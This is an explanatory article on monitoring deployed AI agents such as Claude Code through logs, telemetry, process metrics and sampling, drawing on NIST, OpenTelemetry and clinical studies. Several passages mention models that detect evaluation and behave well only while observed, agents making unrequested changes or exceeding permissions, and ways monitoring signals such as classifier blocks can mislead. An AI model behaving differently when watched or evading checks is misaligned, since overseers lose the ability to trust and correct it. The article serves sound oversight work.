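# Monitoring deployed AI systems with process metrics from logs and usage data

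## What process metrics are and why AI systems are watched with them

A process metric is a number that describes how a computer system and its users behave during operation, such as interruptions per 1,000 actions or the share of requests that end in an error. Operators compute process metrics from the system's logs, so a new value can be ready within minutes. An outcome metric describes the result that matters, such as tasks completed correctly or people harmed. Most organisations that run AI systems would prefer to have outcome metrics. They watch process metrics because they often learn the outcome too late to act on it, or never learn it, and because a jump in a process metric may be the first sign that a system has got worse or become unsafe.

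Hospitals have debated process metrics since the 1960s, and software companies tracked error rates and response times long before they sold AI. Monitoring is harder with AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over several steps by using tools. An agent chooses its own steps, so the same request can take a different path each time, and nobody can specify in advance exactly what a normal run looks like. Operators can instead compare many runs with many earlier ones.

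### The records one request leaves

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a failing test. *Monitoring usage*, Anthropic's documentation for the product's administrators, lists the records the program can then log. The first is a `user_prompt` record with the time and the length of the message. It includes the message's text only if an administrator turns that on. Each request to the model adds an `api_request` record with the model's name, the duration and an estimated cost, and a text reply adds an `assistant_response` record.

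Next, the model requests a run of the test suite. This is a tool call, an action an agent takes through software, such as reading a file or running a command. A `tool_decision` record shows whether the call was accepted or rejected and the source of that decision, such as a saved setting or the developer choosing "No". A `tool_result` record follows only if the call runs. It shows whether the call succeeded, how long it took and, if it failed, the category of error.

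These time-stamped records make up a log. Telemetry is log data and measurements that a running system or a user's device sends automatically to whoever monitors it. More than one party can monitor the same system. For example, a company that uses Claude Code can export telemetry to its own servers, and Anthropic has a separate stream for its own operations.

A log is a flat list that, on a busy service, mixes records from many users, so the records need identifiers that link related ones. A turn is the work a model does between one user message and the next. Claude Code gives the events in a turn the same `prompt.id`, so an analyst can filter on it to retrieve the prompt, model requests and tool results together. A trace is the linked record of all steps taken to serve one request or carry out one task. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, the project whose open standard Claude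 Code uses for its exports, describes a trace as a set of spans, each covering one unit of work. In Claude Code, the prompt is the root span and the tool calls are spans beneath it. Each tool call is split into time spent waiting for permission and time spent running, so an analyst can tell whether a delay came from a slow command or from a developer who took a long time to respond.

A session is a series of turns that someone has chosen to count as one piece of use, and the rule for grouping them has to be stated. Claude Code starts a new `session.id` when the user types `/clear` and usually keeps the old one when the user resumes an earlier conversation. A session can therefore last two minutes or span a weekend.

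Calculating a process metric from these logs takes simple arithmetic. For example, the number of tool calls rejected in a week, divided by the number that came up for a decision and multiplied by 1,000, gives the rejections per 1,000 calls. Which metrics are possible depends on how many of the links between log records survive. Anthropic met this limit in its study of how people use agents. Through its public API, the interface by which other companies' software calls its models, it can see agents at thousands of customers, but it analysed each tool call separately and could not reconstruct the longer sequences. In Claude Code it can follow a whole workflow from start to finish, but only for that product. It could therefore measure how long an agent runs without human intervention in Claude Code, but not across its API customers.

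### Structure, process and outcome

The contrast between process and outcome comes from medicine. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, Avedis Donabedian (1966, reprinted 2005) distinguished three things an assessor can examine. Structure is the setting of care, meaning the facilities, equipment and staff qualifications. Process is the care itself, for example whether the doctor took a complete history and had good grounds for the treatment. Outcome is whether the patient survived, recovered and regained function.

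For a coding agent, one structural measure is whether the company has set the agent to ask before running a command. A process measure is the number of rejections per 1,000 tool calls. An outcome measure is whether the repaired software still works for customers a month later.

Donabedian wrote that outcomes remain "the ultimate validators" of the quality of care, but he thought they were hard to interpret. Many things besides the care affect them, and a bad aggregate result doesn't show where the fault lies. If the repaired software crashes, for example, the agent may have written a poor fix, the developer may have described the wrong bug, or a colleague may have broken it afterwards. Process measures assess more directly whether someone did the work properly, but he called the resulting estimates "less stable and less final". Structure is the easiest to record, but its connection to process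 and outcomes is often the least established.

He also saw that whether something counts as process or outcome depends on the question, because most ends are means to something further. For example, a passing test is the goal of the agent's job but only a step towards working software.

Process measures depend on records, and Donabedian asked whether a reviewer who reads a hospital chart is rating the care or the chart. He cites a hospital whose pathologist reported uterine hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the lining of the womb, in 60 to 65 per cent of curettages. The investigator Lembcke put the true figure at between five and eight per cent. A hyperplasia rate computed from the pathologist's reports would have been about ten times too high, and missing records also cause errors.

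Later work in health care mostly uses both process and outcome measures. *Developing process measures in value-based healthcare*, a study of care for aortic valve disease, notes that hospitals can often collect process measures faster than outcomes and feed them back in real time, but warns that looking at process alone could lead hospitals to improve the wrong things. Inferring good outcomes from good process also requires empirical evidence that the two are linked, as *On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators* states. For most AI metrics, nobody has yet published such evidence.

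### Why the outcome is so often missing

Some outcomes are known only after a long delay. *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care*, in its account of Japanese hospitals, notes that the usual outcome measure in cancer care is survival after five years. A hospital that waits for this measure is learning about treatment it gave five years ago. AI developers replace their models much faster than that, so an outcome that takes a year to appear may well describe a model no longer in service. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the lack of ground truth, meaning trustworthy labels of what was correct, among the main barriers to monitoring. It quotes earlier work that describes such labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely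 unavailable".

Other outcomes happen outside what the log records. For example, a bug may appear in a customer's shop weeks after the developer closed the session. A company that supplies a model to other businesses has even less information, since it learns how people use the model only if those businesses monitor that use and report it.

Some failures are also too rare for a count of them to show whether the risk has changed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. A team might go a year without one such deletion and still not know whether the danger had doubled. Attempts that a user stopped in time are likely to be more frequent, and logs can record them.

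There are also outcomes that only an expert can judge. SWE-bench tests agents on repairing real software and marks the repairs with automated tests. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the software's maintainers would reject half of the repairs that pass. Automated tests cost almost nothing to run, but no company can pay for a skilled maintainer to review every request.

Developers test AI systems a great deal before release, but those tests can't fully show how a system will behave in use. Rao and colleagues point out that most of them happen in controlled environments, with a fixed model and a fixed set of inputs. Real users make requests that testers didn't anticipate, and a deployed model depends on servers, tools and filters that can each fail. Researchers have also found models that detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in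 use.

Tests that report only pass or fail also hide how serious a failure was. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, and note that an agent that fails through a small syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the code. Their argument is about benchmarks, where the evaluator has an answer key. A deployed system has no answer key for most of its traffic, so the case for examining the agent's steps seems stronger there, even though interpretations of those steps are harder to check.

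### Symptom, cause and exposure

Process metrics do different jobs, and the fields in Claude Code's records are enough to show how.

A symptom metric shows that something is going badly for the user. One example is how often developers choose "No" at a permission prompt (logged as `user_reject`) or dismiss it without answering (logged as `user_abort`). If these events become more common, something may be wrong, but the counts don't show the cause. The model may have gotten worse, the tasks may have gotten harder, or a new group of cautious users may have joined.

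A cause metric indicates why a problem may be happening. For example, a rise in the error category `Error:ENOENT`, the standard code for a file that does not exist, suggests that the agent is guessing at file names or has lost access to a folder. A cause metric can also change when no one is worse off, such as when the program retries a failed request and the second attempt works.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks tool calls in the user's place. If refused calls double overnight, the agent may be attempting worse things, or a server may be down. An analyst can usually tell the difference using the field `classifier_verdict`, which separates calls that the classifier blocked from calls that the program refused because it could not reach the classifier. But Anthropic warns that a check that fails partway through can also end as "block", which makes a partial outage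 look like a run of dangerous behaviour.

An exposure metric measures how much opportunity there is for harm. For example, Claude Code records the permission mode for each tool call, and one mode, `bypassPermissions`, skips the permission prompts. If the share of calls in that mode rises from 5 to 20 per cent, there is more opportunity for harm, even if none has occurred.

A team that confuses exposure with symptoms can misread a trend. Users who see no prompts cannot reject anything, so rejections per 1,000 tool calls will fall as more users switch to `bypassPermissions`. A team that watches only this number will think the agent has improved, when in fact fewer people are checking it.

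### What NIST found, and where process metrics belong

NIST AI 800-4, published by Rao and colleagues in March 2026, is an attempt to survey the whole field of monitoring deployed AI. Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation drafted a set of categories from 23 papers, with some help from three language models prompted with the abstracts. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, with 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 from outside government, and 157 people at a session of the NIST AI Consortium. These counts add up to 216, although the report also gives a total of more than 250 participants. The reading list grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The report is therefore good evidence of what practitioners said they lacked in the middle of 2025, but it does not test whether any monitoring method works.

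Its central finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terms are still at an early stage. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one attendee said. Another complained that every use case has its own logic for computing metrics, which stops anyone from building shared tools.

The vocabulary is unsettled, so two companies that both publish "interruptions per session" may be counting different things. The NIST report defines telemetry as the collection of remote data from sensors, while OpenTelemetry uses the word for any data a system emits about its own behaviour. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which contains the common naming rules for agents' records, has the status "Development".

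NIST sorts monitoring into six categories, and process metrics can serve most of them:

| NIST category | What it asks | Illustrative process metric |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of tool calls that fail, for each model version |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Share of model requests that return a server error |
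| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | User rejections per 1,000 tool calls |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Calls blocked as attempts to move data out, per 1,000 |
| Compliance | Does it keep to laws and rules? | Share of tool calls in a permission mode that company policy forbids |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | None directly; session counts show only the scale of use |

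The operational category is the easiest to monitor because logs record server errors directly. Process metrics can add the most in the human factors category. The workshops and papers identified more unsolved problems there than in any other category, including that practitioners make too little use of the telemetry they already have.

The metric in the functionality row is only a proxy for whether the system does what the user wants. OpenTelemetry gives the example of an online shop that is up 100 per cent of the time but doesn't always add the black shoes to the basket when a customer clicks on them. Similarly, an agent can complete every tool call without an error but still edit the wrong file. Security is even harder to monitor, because a model that can tell it is being observed might behave well only while it is observed.

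These metrics mostly miss large-scale impacts. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who ask how anyone would record a harm spread over thousands of people and perhaps invisible in each of them. No single session contains such a harm, and adding up sessions will not reveal it unless someone already knows what to count. Workshop attendees also raised the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are plentiful instead of where the problem is likely to be. A company can have a year of excellent response-time charts but no data for the last row of the table.

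## Choosing what to measure

A team that picks its metrics by looking through the fields already in its logs will end up charting whatever is easy to chart, which is the streetlight effect again. It is safer to start from a failure and work towards the records that failure would leave:

1. Name the failure precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened.
2. Write down how it would come about, one event after another.
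3. For each event, list the log records it would leave.
4. Keep the records that appear early and have few innocent causes.

The first step requires some knowledge of how one's own system fails. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, advise companies to review a sample of runs with experts in the field, because the typical failures of coding agents may not be the main ones for an agent that checks compliance with a policy, for example. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Meta did this for their own coding agent. The engineers studied hundreds of runs that developers had marked "Dislike" and found three main classes of failure: departures from what the user asked for, reasoning problems such as endless loops, and failed tool calls. Starting from complaints misses the failures that users haven't noticed.

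### An agent that edits files it has not read

Suppose the failure is that a coding agent breaks working software because it changed a file without knowing what was in it. A developer asks for a change to an online shop's checkout page. The agent guesses the file's contents from its name instead of opening it, then sends an edit. The edit tool may reject the call because the text to be replaced isn't there, or accept it and overwrite something important. Tests then fail, and the agent patches the same file again. The developer interrupts and undoes the work, or notices nothing, and customers find the fault a week later.

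Nearly every event in this story leaves a record. Customer complaints are the best evidence of harm, but they come last. Interruptions come sooner, though developers interrupt the agent for many reasons. Failed tests come sooner still, but an agent doing good work also fails tests. Rejected edits are early and fairly specific, but counting them misses the edits that went through, which are the dangerous ones. The earliest record is an edit call with no earlier read of the same file in the session. The team could count these edits to unread files per 100 edits.

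Edits to files the agent hasn't opened can have innocent causes too. The agent may have created the file a minute earlier, the developer may have pasted its contents into the request, or a shell command may have printed it. The team can handle some of these cases with fixed rules, such as excluding files the agent created and counting a command that prints a file as a read. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) applies similar text-matching rules to raw agent logs. Its rules distinguish opening a whole file from reading a chosen range of lines, and a clean edit from one that causes a syntax error or changes a file the agent has already edited.

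Research on coding benchmarks covers some related signals. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), 123 of 500 runs failed. The failed runs went through the editing loop 8.4 times on average, compared with 5.1 for the successful ones, and their error rate at the editing step was 0.31, compared with 0.12. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) describes "blind editing", in which an agent edits repeatedly without testing and accumulates errors that are hard to debug later. Both findings are consistent with the explanation above, but hard tasks could also produce more edits, errors and failures without any of these causing the others.

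Errors alone are a weak signal of whether a run will fail. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), 74 per cent of successful runs received visible error signals, and failed runs received them at a similar rate. But while recovery was still possible, the agent responded to at least one error signal in 92 per cent of successful runs, compared with 37 per cent of failed runs (presumably counting only runs that received one). A team that logs rejected edits should therefore also log whether the agent next read the file or sent much the same edit again.

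The unit of measurement also matters. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, applied fixed rules to 2,500 runs by three coding agents and found that the choice of file was too coarse to separate success from failure. Successful and failed runs differed more clearly in which function the agent edited and how it finished the job. The unread-edit metric is also too coarse, because an agent can open a 3,000-line file, read the first 50 lines and edit line 2,000. A stricter version would count edits to lines the agent hadn't read. Shu and colleagues also found that search loops were the most stable sign of difficulty, while other warning patterns depended on how they split the data. They treat such patterns as a way to choose which runs to inspect, and don't claim to find the root cause of each failure.

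### Five families of metrics

If a team repeats this exercise for a dozen failures, most of its metrics will fall into five families. The table gives examples, each with a failure that a change in the metric could reveal and a harmless explanation for the same change.

| Family | Metric | Failure it could reveal | Innocent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Share of requests ending in an error | A server fault or a bad release | One customer's script sends malformed requests |
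| Service | Latency (time taken to respond) | Overloaded servers | Users send longer documents |
| Service | Share of requests that miss the cache | A bug that alters or drops earlier parts of a conversation | Users return after long breaks |
| Form of output | Answers with unexpected characters, such as Chinese in an English reply | A fault in generating the text | Requests for translation |
| Form of output | Length of answers | Answers cut short or padded | More requests for summaries |
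| Form of output | Share of requests refused | An over-strict model or filter | A wave of harmful requests |
| Agent behaviour | Repeated failed tool calls | The agent ignores error messages | An outside website is down |
| Agent behaviour | Loops of identical calls | The agent is stuck | The agent is checking on a slow job |
| Agent behaviour | Reads per edit | Careless editing or aimless searching | New projects have few files to read |
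| User response | Interruptions per 100 turns | The agent is going the wrong way | The user already has what they need |
| User response | Regenerations (requests for a new answer to the same prompt) | Poor first answers | Users want several versions |
| User response | Edits to drafts and overrides of recommendations | Poor suggestions | Personal style |
| Safeguards | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | More misuse | A more sensitive detector |
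| Safeguards | Blocked actions per 1,000 tool calls | The agent is exceeding its permissions | A stricter policy |

*Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (Moshkovich and Zeltyn, 2025) compares engineers who watch latency, cost, tool use and human input to physicians who track vital signs to catch trouble before a heart attack. The paper offers a proposal without data, but the comparison fits most service metrics, which reveal symptoms rather than causes. Cache misses point more directly to a cause. Providers often store the processed beginning of a conversation so that the model doesn't have to process it again with each new message. The stored copy helps only if the new request begins with the same text, so a jump in misses may mean that some software is changing the conversation before it reaches the model.

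Metrics that describe the form of a reply can be computed without judging whether the answer is right. For example, a short program can count characters from the wrong alphabet in every reply. When nearly all traffic is in English, a cluster of these characters probably indicates a fault. Reply length and refusals are harder to interpret because both depend heavily on what users ask for.

Nanda and colleagues at Meta used a language model to look for four kinds of misbehaviour in about 42,800 production agent runs over five weeks. It flagged failure to follow instructions in 16 per cent of runs, failed tool calls in 14 per cent, unrequested changes in almost 7 per cent and loops in 5 per cent, with at least one of these in 29 per cent. One indicator of a loop was three or more identical or similar tool calls in a row. That rule is simple, but repeated calls can also have innocent causes.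 Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, list repeated searches as a warning pattern but note that some happen because the earlier search found nothing.

Nanda and colleagues also compared two models on the same measures. Failures to follow instructions were less common with Claude Opus 4.5 than with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2 against 18.7 per cent), but loops were more common (3.6 against 2.2 per cent). A team that tracked only one of these measures would therefore have reached a different conclusion about which model was better depending on which it chose. Developers may also have given the two models different work, so the differences may not come from the models alone.

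### Metrics with no fixed good direction

A lower error rate is nearly always better, but for many of the other metrics in the table, neither high nor low values are consistently better. One example is reads per edit, which was used as evidence in a public dispute over Claude Code in 2026. A low value may mean that the agent edits files it doesn't understand, while a high value may mean that it is careful or that it is lost. *NL2Repo-Bench* describes weaker models that alternated between listing folders and reading files, often without editing anything. Nanda and colleagues treat repeated reading of an unchanged file as misbehaviour that their system should correct. Six reads and two edits give three reads per edit whether the agent read six relevant files or the same file six times.

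Safeguard metrics have the same problem. The number of blocked actions can fall because the detector has stopped working, and the number of refusals can fall either because the model has become better at recognising harmless requests or because it now helps with harmful ones.

Human intervention can fall for reasons unrelated to the model. Meta built a second system that monitors the agent and, when it detects misbehaviour, inserts a correction that the developer can't see. In a 15-day trial that split live traffic in half, Nanda and colleagues found that this system significantly reduced engineers' interventions per session, even though the underlying agent was the same in both halves. The decline was therefore not evidence of a better model, although the developers' experience may well have improved.

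### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

User responses are especially hard to interpret because people change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracked this change in interactive Claude Code sessions. It plotted the rates of approvals and interruptions against users' number of previous sessions, for users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. It measured autonomy by the length of each turn, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it.

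Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran Claude with full auto-approval, approving no action by hand, in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this share had risen to over 40 per cent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in about 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. The median turn length stayed near 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then declined somewhat.

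Anthropic reads the first two trends as a change in how people supervise Claude. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop Claude midway. Experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong, and Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that they are actively monitoring it. Anthropic also points out that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. Better models alone should have produced a jump at each release, so Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed.

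That reading is plausible, but habituation would produce similar numbers. People who tire of permission prompts may switch them off without having learned when to trust Claude. Suppose that users interrupt 1 per cent of turns when they approve each action and 21 per cent when they auto-approve, and that these rates never change. With 20 per cent of turns on auto-approval, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5 per cent. With 40 per cent, it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 21 = 9 per cent. The two rates are invented to fit, but they show that the switch to auto-approval could account for the whole rise in interruptions even if nobody had become more watchful within either mode. The Decoder's article on the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, stresses that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of steps pass without intervening. Those users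 may have been watching and seen nothing wrong, or they may not have been watching.

Anthropic mentions two further explanations in a footnote. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so part of the shift may come from people switching to the setting they wanted all along.

The users at the two ends of the curve may also be different people. Someone who signed up just after 19 September and reached 750 sessions by the study's publication averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the beginning. An analyst could test this by looking at the first 50 sessions of only those users who later reached 750.

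Changes in who uses the product also affect turn length. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic gives this as one reason the longest turns became shorter, along with the return from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), supports the idea that the case mix, the mix of tasks and users behind a metric, was changing. In about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent, while writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20 per cent. A novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about twelve. After adjustment for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert added only about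 9 per cent, or roughly 40 per cent in total. Much of the raw gap therefore came from differences in the work people were doing and the models they used.

The longest turns may also include runs that were stuck. In *Failure as a Process*, 82 per cent of failed recoveries carried on without making progress. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and in 17 per cent the user stopped Claude because it was slow, hanging or doing too much. A metric based on one turn in a thousand could be quite sensitive to such cases. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy.

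The same list shows that an interruption isn't always a complaint. In 32 per cent of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 7 per cent the user had received enough help to carry on alone, and in another 7 per cent they wanted to do the next step themselves.

Experienced outside users intervened more often, but Anthropic's own staff intervened less. Between August and December, the staff's average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic counts this as progress, and there is some support for that view because the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled over the same months. The study doesn't report outside users' success rates by experience, so it is harder to tell whether their rise from 5 to 9 per cent is good or bad.

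### Drafts that clinicians leave unedited

In medicine, some AI systems draft text for a clinician to check and sign. The share of drafts that go out unedited is easy to log, but a high share can mean either that the drafts are good or that clinicians aren't reading them.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which software listened to clinic visits and drafted the notes. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used it for 7,545 notes. They rated 356 of the drafts for errors and found that 19 (5.3 per cent) contained at least one that posed a serious risk of harm if left uncorrected. The vendor separately supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians had changed a median of 9 per cent of the words and had left 143 notes (14.9 per cent) unedited.

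The figure of 14.9 per cent does not show how many of the 143 unedited notes entered the medical record with a dangerous mistake. The number would be about eight if serious errors were as common in those notes as in the rated ones, and zero if the physicians left a draft alone only when it was right.

Heavy editing is also hard to interpret. The physicians found no fault with 68 per cent of the drafts they rated, yet they left only 15 per cent untouched, so many of their edits were probably matters of taste. The ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34 per cent of the words, about four times as much as the family doctors, even though they gave the top score to all 26 drafts they rated. Those were small samples from three physicians, but they are enough to show that more editing doesn't always mean a worse draft. Average editing per physician ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent,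 so the overall figure can change just because different physicians are using the tool.

There is good reason to worry that users will accept AI drafts without reading them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The experimenters planted the errors, in 12 of 40 cases, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a real clinic. Still, the experiment shows that people can accept bad suggestions about as readily as good ones, in which case a log would show few overrides even while the advice was failing.

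Omissions are especially dangerous because the reader has to notice what is missing. They were the most common error at Davis, in 18 per cent of rated drafts. Checking drafts does help when people do it. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a finding that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent.

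The use of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages can vary widely between studies. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health workers in New York used 19.4 per cent of the drafts. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians at a hospital outside the English-speaking world used the draft as a template for 58 per cent of messages. The gap may come from differences in the drafts, the staff, the kinds of message or the definition of "use". Usage may track quality, since it rose from 12 to 20 per cent in New York after the health system refined its prompts. But *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots edited nearly every draft, although evaluators often rated AI replies as comparable to clinicians' replies.

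Reading time is a second metric that can help show whether a clinician left a draft unchanged because it was good or because they didn't read it. The hospital study of draft replies also recorded how long clinicians read before they acted, and found that longer reading offset the time saved in writing. A note signed without changes after two seconds was almost certainly not read, while one signed after ninety seconds may have been. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking both heavily edited and unedited notes to detect changes in physicians' vigilance early. They also suggest that several reviewers compare notes with transcripts of the visits. A hospital that did this each month for a random sample of its unedited notes could estimate how many unedited notes contained errors.

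## Deciding what to log and finding what is missing

Reading time can help distinguish a careful clinician from a careless one only if the software recorded it while the draft was open. A team can't add new fields to past logs, so it has to choose what to record before it knows which questions it will need to answer. It also has to find out which records are missing. Coverage is the share of relevant events or sessions that appear in the records being analysed. If failures are more likely than successes to go unrecorded, worse logging can make a system seem to improve even though its performance hasn't changed.

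### The fields a record needs

One way to choose fields is to imagine that a metric has just jumped and ask what the team would want to know next.

| Field | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Time of the event and time the record arrived | Did the change begin before or after the new release? Is today's low count real, or are records still on their way? |
| Request identifier | Did three requests fail, or did one request fail three times? |
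| Session identifier | Had the agent opened this file earlier in the same piece of work? |
| Model version, requested and served | Did a new model cause the change? |
| Version of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) | Did someone's edit to the instructions cause it? |
| Settings, such as the limit on reply length | Did a new default cause it? |
| Server pool | Is the fault confined to some of the machines? |
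| Tool name, arguments and result | Which file did the agent edit, and did the edit work? |
| User's action | Did the user accept, reject, interrupt or undo the work? |
| How the session ended | Did the agent finish, or did the records just stop? |

The table has two times because records can arrive late. A developer who works on a plane may upload Tuesday's records on Thursday, so Tuesday's total keeps growing for days. A team that looks only at event times will always see a dip in the most recent days.

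It is easy to forget to log the server pool, since users never see it. Suppose that 5 per cent of requests go to a faulty pool, where 20 per cent of them fail, while only 2 per cent fail in the other pools. The overall failure rate is then 2.9 per cent, which looks like a slight worsening of the whole service. If each record includes the pool, the team can see that one pool is failing at ten times the normal rate.

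The log also needs to include uneventful cases. If the software records when a user rejects a tool call but not when the user accepts one, the team can count rejections but can't calculate a rejection rate.

*BekchiAI* (Toruk, 2026) describes a small set of event types for agents that covers most of the table. Each session begins with a start event and ends with an outcome. In between, the log records model calls, tool calls, tool results, web addresses visited and actions that a policy denied. Another event records the agent's plan, which lists the tools and addresses it intends to use. An analyst can compare the plan with the later calls and count the tools the agent used without planning to. Toruk ran this design on a benchmark, so it is a useful template but has not yet been shown to work on live traffic.

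### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is developing common names for such fields so that one dashboard can read records from many suppliers. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines one kind of span for a call to a model and another for running a tool. Every field has a requirement level:

- Each model call must carry the type of operation and the provider's name.
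- Some fields are compulsory under a condition, such as the error type when a call fails, or the conversation identifier when the software has it available.
- The served model, the reason the model stopped writing, the tool's name and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) are only recommended.
- Message text, system instructions, tool arguments and tool results are opt-in, so software that follows the convention omits them until someone turns them on.

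OpenTelemetry made the text opt-in because it is often sensitive and bulky. But a team that leaves it off can't compute the previous section's metric, edits to unread files, because the file's name is in the tool arguments. The team would know that an agent made 40 edits and 25 reads, but not whether it read the files it edited.

OpenTelemetry suggests recording the text directly on the spans where volume is manageable and privacy rules allow it, such as in testing before release. For live systems with sensitive data or large volumes, it recommends storing the text separately, under stricter access controls, and putting only a reference on the span. A team can also check on the user's machine whether the agent had already opened the file, and send only a yes or no. This exposes very little, but it fixes the definition in advance. If the team later wants to count edits to unread lines instead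 of unread files, it has to collect new data. A middle course is to replace each file name with a code that is the same every time, so an analyst can match reads to edits without seeing the names.

OpenTelemetry's convention for model calls also has no field for the version of the prompt or for what the user did next, so a team has to add its own. The provider's name is a compulsory field, but OpenTelemetry acknowledges that it reflects the recording software's best knowledge and may be wrong, because many companies offer models through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. The separate fields for the requested and served models can help identify the system that answered.

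These conventions are still changing. Version 1.37 renamed the field `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to Greptime (2026), a database vendor. A dashboard that filters on the old name will lose records as each team upgrades, which will look like a gradual fall in traffic. OpenTelemetry asks existing recording software to keep sending the old format unless someone switches it over, so a large company can have both formats in its logs for a long time.

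In June 2026, the OpenTelemetry project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository so that they could develop independently. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they still had "Development" status and no official release as of 21 August. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a product that exports data in this format, but still advises readers not to assume that the names are final. It is safest to store the convention version in every record and to treat an upgrade as a possible cause of any jump in a metric on the same day.

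Wang also points out that a span exists only if the software running the agent emits it. Even if a company adopts the whole convention, it can have no record of tools its own programmers wrote unless they add the recording code. The spans also don't expose a model's hidden reasoning.

### Sampling before and after a trace ends

Busy services often keep only some of their traces to save money. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes two methods. Head sampling selects traces as early as possible, usually by using their identifiers to pick a fixed share, such as 5 per cent. Tail sampling selects traces once all or most of each trace is available, using rules such as keeping every trace that contains an error.

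Head sampling keeps successes and failures at the same rate, so it doesn't bias estimates of how often each occurs, but it loses most of the rare events. Suppose that 10 of a service's 100,000 daily traces contain a dangerous action. With 5 per cent head sampling, the team would see none of the ten on about 60 per cent of days (0.95^10).

The sampler also has very little information to work with. OpenTelemetry asks developers to supply a few fields when a model call's span begins, including the requested model and the server's address, because samplers may use them. A head sampler can therefore keep extra traffic from a new model, but it can't keep extra failures because the error type isn't known until a call fails.

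Tail sampling preserves the errors but distorts any rate that an analyst computes without correcting for the sampling. If 100 of 1,000 traces contain an error, and the sampler keeps all 100 and 5 per cent of the other 900, the stored data contain 100 errors in 145 traces, an error rate of 69 per cent. To recover the true rate, the analyst has to count each ordinary trace 20 times, which gives 100 errors in 1,000 traces. The analyst can do this only if each record includes its sampling probability. If someone later changes the 5 per cent to 10 per cent, the uncorrected error rate falls from 69 to 53 per cent even though the service has not changed.

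A sampling rule that keeps traces with errors identifies only the failures that the software recognised as errors. If an agent edits the wrong file without triggering an error message, the trace looks ordinary, and the sampler discards it at the same rate as traces of successful work. A sampler that waits a fixed time before deciding may also discard a 45-minute run before the error occurs.

OpenTelemetry warns that a tail sampler may fall back to simpler methods when it can't keep up with the volume of data. The same overload may also be causing requests to fail. The sampler would then stop sampling errors at a higher rate just as they became common, and the chart could show errors falling during an outage.

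Counting before sampling avoids most of these problems. The service adds every request and error to running totals, and the sampler then decides which full traces to keep for investigation. OpenTelemetry says sampling may not be appropriate for data used only in aggregate, since software can compute the totals in advance. It also says that 1 per cent or less of a high-volume service's traffic can represent the rest very accurately. That is true of simple rates on large, uniform traffic, but agents' runs vary a great deal, and sampling may leave hardly any traces for a small group such as one customer's sessions.

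### Other ways records go missing

Sampling is at least deliberate, and someone can look up the rule. Most other gaps are harder to see.

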